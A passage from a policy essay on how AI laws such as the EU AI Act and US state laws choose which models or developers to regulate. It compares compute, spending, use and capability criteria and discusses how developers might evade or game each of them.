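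Kumar and Manning say that the choice between an absolute and a relative threshold depends partly on whether danger comes from the amount of compute or from being close to the frontier. A model that can help someone make a weapon can still do so after a larger model appears. A relative threshold keeps the regulator's workload steady, but models that fall below it as it rises may be as dangerous as before.

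The AI Act combines a relative test of capability with a fixed presumption at 10^25 FLOP. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the Act has no formula for adjusting that figure automatically. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. According to Bertuzzi, the Commission still hadn't committed to a change two months later, although experts and EU governments had urged one.

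Another option is to measure "effective compute", which would adjust for better training methods much as economists adjust prices for inflation. Pistillo and colleagues note that there is no agreed way to calculate it.

### Regulating the developer

Dean Ball argued in 2024 that compute thresholds work poorly over time. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) instead propose regulating the companies that build the most advanced AI. Their sample wording would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of advanced, general AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

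Ball and Ramakrishnan compare banks with drug companies. A manufacturer can do little to make a drug riskier once it has left the factory, so regulators can approve each drug separately. But a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe financial product dangerous, so regulators supervise the whole bank. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks, partly because some dangers don't come from any single model. A foreign government might steal a secret training method, or an employee might sabotage the company's security. A company might also connect a highly capable agent that contains little information about biological weapons to a weaker model that contains more.

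Regulating the company also avoids arguments about what counts as a new model. Developers constantly fine-tune and combine their models, so a law that requires a report on each new one has to define which changes matter. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that companies instead report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies they find in their models. Between these regular reports, companies would also report major decisions, such as changing a system in a way likely to make it much more capable.

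A company could try to avoid the rule by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious among so few developers. Another objection is that smaller companies may build dangerous models too. If such models became common, Ball and Ramakrishnan would want heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure, but they admit they have no very good answer for how to regulate the models.

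They also expect a spending threshold to need changing much less often than a threshold for models. Anthropic's spending gives some reason to doubt this. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the company's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. It has been growing about fourfold a year, nearly as fast as training compute for frontier models. Some of that money pays for serving customers rather than for research, but research budgets have probably grown quickly too. An outdated spending threshold would still do less damage than an outdated compute threshold if it covered only a few extra companies rather than hundreds of models.

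The American state laws already partly apply this idea, because their heaviest duties depend on the developer's revenue as well as a model's compute. Spending seems a better way than revenue to identify companies at the frontier. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors and no customers can train a very capable model while staying below any revenue threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest another hybrid as a possible intermediate step, in which training a single model above 10^26 FLOP would bring all of a company's risky activities under the law.

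### Rules for models in use

A model can become more dangerous after release if people fine-tune it, give it new tools or run it with far more compute. Rules for models in use are meant to deal with those changes. Ansari divides possible mechanisms into monitoring what people do with a model, verifying claims about how a provider runs it, and enforcing limits. For example, a rule could require cloud companies to identify customers who run AI on a very large scale. Incident reporting serves a similar purpose. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds it in many existing frameworks, though their deadlines differ.

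Ansari finds that 15 of 20 such mechanisms could use technology that large providers already run commercially. But they work best when the provider cooperates, and none would be adequate against a technically advanced state that ran the model itself. They are also much less effective when people run open models on their own computers. Monitoring individual requests affects users' privacy far more than monitoring a training run does.

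For the hiring tool, such a rule might require employers to record whom the tool rejects and check for unfair patterns. This could reveal a problem that began when an employer changed the tool's settings, which tests before release would have missed.

### Staying below a compute threshold

A developer whose model is close to a compute threshold can train it a little less to stay below it. If the model is weaker as a result, the rule may have reduced the risk. But the developer may make up the loss with better data, distillation or more inference compute. The model is then as capable as it would have been, but the developer has fewer duties.

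The developer can also look for a favourable way to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include work repeated after a training run crashes, or a failed experiment that added nothing to the model. Counting is harder when AI does the research. If a model above the threshold invents a more efficient design and its developer uses that design to train a model below the threshold, lawmakers would have to decide whether the new model should count too.

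A rule for counting training compute can even discourage safety work. Suppose training a model has used 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, and its developer wants to use another 2 × 10^23 to train it to refuse dangerous requests. If the rule counts all training, the extra training puts the model over the EU threshold. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes standards that would reduce gaming without penalising such safety training. The AI Act's count covers activities intended to improve a model's capabilities, which may leave out pure safety training. If it does, developers have a reason to describe as much of their training as they can as safety work.

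Pistillo and colleagues mention proposals to monitor compute use below the threshold, so that regulators can notice when a developer splits its work among several suppliers. Developers might also move their training to a country with looser rules. The EU reduces the benefit of moving because its duties apply to models sold in the EU, wherever the developer trained them.

The Commission's power to designate a model is the main safeguard against training just below the threshold. In the example with 200 models, the Commission could designate the two dangerous models that the filter missed, but someone would first have to suspect them. A specialised model with few users might not attract the attention that a popular model is likely to get from researchers and from the scientific panel that can warn the Commission.

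### Tuning to a test, or not looking

Capability thresholds create different incentives. Pistillo and colleagues warn that developers could train models to get particular scores on known tests without changing the models' underlying abilities. A developer might do this to look good on a safety test or to do badly on a test of dangerous skills. Keeping some of the questions secret and having outsiders run the tests both make this harder.

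Ball and Ramakrishnan also worry that developers would avoid looking for dangerous abilities. If heavy duties begin when a developer discovers that its model can help with a cyberattack, the developer has a reason not to investigate. The public currently depends on developers for much of what it knows about the risks, so such a rule could leave everyone less informed.

A two-stage design partly solves this problem. Because compute determines which models need testing, a developer above the threshold can't avoid the test by remaining ignorant. It could still test carelessly, so regulators need a way to check its results. The European Commission can do this by evaluating models itself. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market.

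### Wording the purpose narrowly

Under a use criterion, a provider's easiest response may be to change how it describes the system. It could advertise the hiring tool as software that "organises applications" while leaving the ranking feature in place. This is harder under the Commission's draft guidelines, because the way the provider markets the system also counts. The rule on safety components goes further, because it depends on the danger of a failure rather than on the stated purpose.

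The Act also gives providers a reason to describe their systems' purposes carefully. If a customer turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one, the customer becomes responsible for it, and the original provider normally has to help. The 2026 amendment, in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the text, specifies that this help includes documentation, known failure modes and technical access. It still exempts a provider that has clearly specified that nobody should change its system into a high-risk one. The exemption is fair to a company that truly doesn't want its software used in hiring, but the statement takes almost no effort to write, and it leaves the customer to meet the high-risk duties with less information.

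Registration helps authorities check providers who claim an exemption. A provider might accept that recruitment software is on the high-risk list but argue that its tool performs only a narrow procedural task. Because the provider has to register the tool and keep a written assessment, authorities can find the claim and ask for the reasons. They could check a sample each year, starting with tools that process a lot of personal data. They won't find a provider who claims that its tool isn't on the list at all, because that provider won't register it.

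### Is the extra complexity worth it?

The effect of combining criteria depends on whether a system has to meet all of them or only one. Suppose a law uses two unrelated criteria, each of which flags 80% of dangerous models and 20% of harmless ones.

| Rule | Dangerous models flagged | Harmless models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| **One criterion alone** | 80% | 20% |
| **Both required** | 64% | 4% |
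| **Either is enough** | 96% | 36% |

Real criteria overlap, so the differences would usually be smaller. Requiring both criteria also makes a rule easier to avoid. A developer can escape California's heaviest duties by staying below either the compute threshold or the revenue threshold. In the EU, a developer that stays below the compute threshold may still have its model designated. An "either" rule is therefore better for deciding which models to test, where false alarms do little harm, and a "both" rule is better for imposing expensive duties.

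Every additional criterion also gives people something else to disagree about. If two officials disagree in 10% of cases on each of three unrelated criteria, they will disagree on at least one criterion in about 27% of cases. Many of those disagreements won't matter under an "either" rule, because the system clearly meets another criterion, but under a "both" rule a single disputed criterion can decide the outcome.

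Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that American states with the same threshold might count compute differently, so a model could fall under the law in one state but not in another. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have CAISI, the federal testing body, develop a single definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it over time. This would reduce the differences between states, but developers would find it harder to predict whether the definition would cover their next model.

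A more complex rule can also save work by reducing the number of models that need a full test. Suppose each test takes five people four weeks, and each person works 45 weeks a year. Testing all 200 models in the example would occupy about 89 people for a year. Testing only the 60 flagged models would take about 27 people, and testing 15 models under a relative threshold would take about 7. Stan reports that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026, so it could not test every model itself even if its staff did nothing else. For a regulator of that size, a filter saves far more work than it adds.

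Company-level rules also seem worth adding for duties that concern the whole company, such as protecting secrets from theft. A relative threshold is harder to justify, because it can exempt a model just because a rival has trained a larger one. Reviewing a fixed threshold every year and announcing changes before they apply would control the workload almost as well. Developers would also know their duties before they started training. The law should set the review date. Pistillo and colleagues cite a survey in which American federal agencies were more likely to review their rules when they had a clear review interval.
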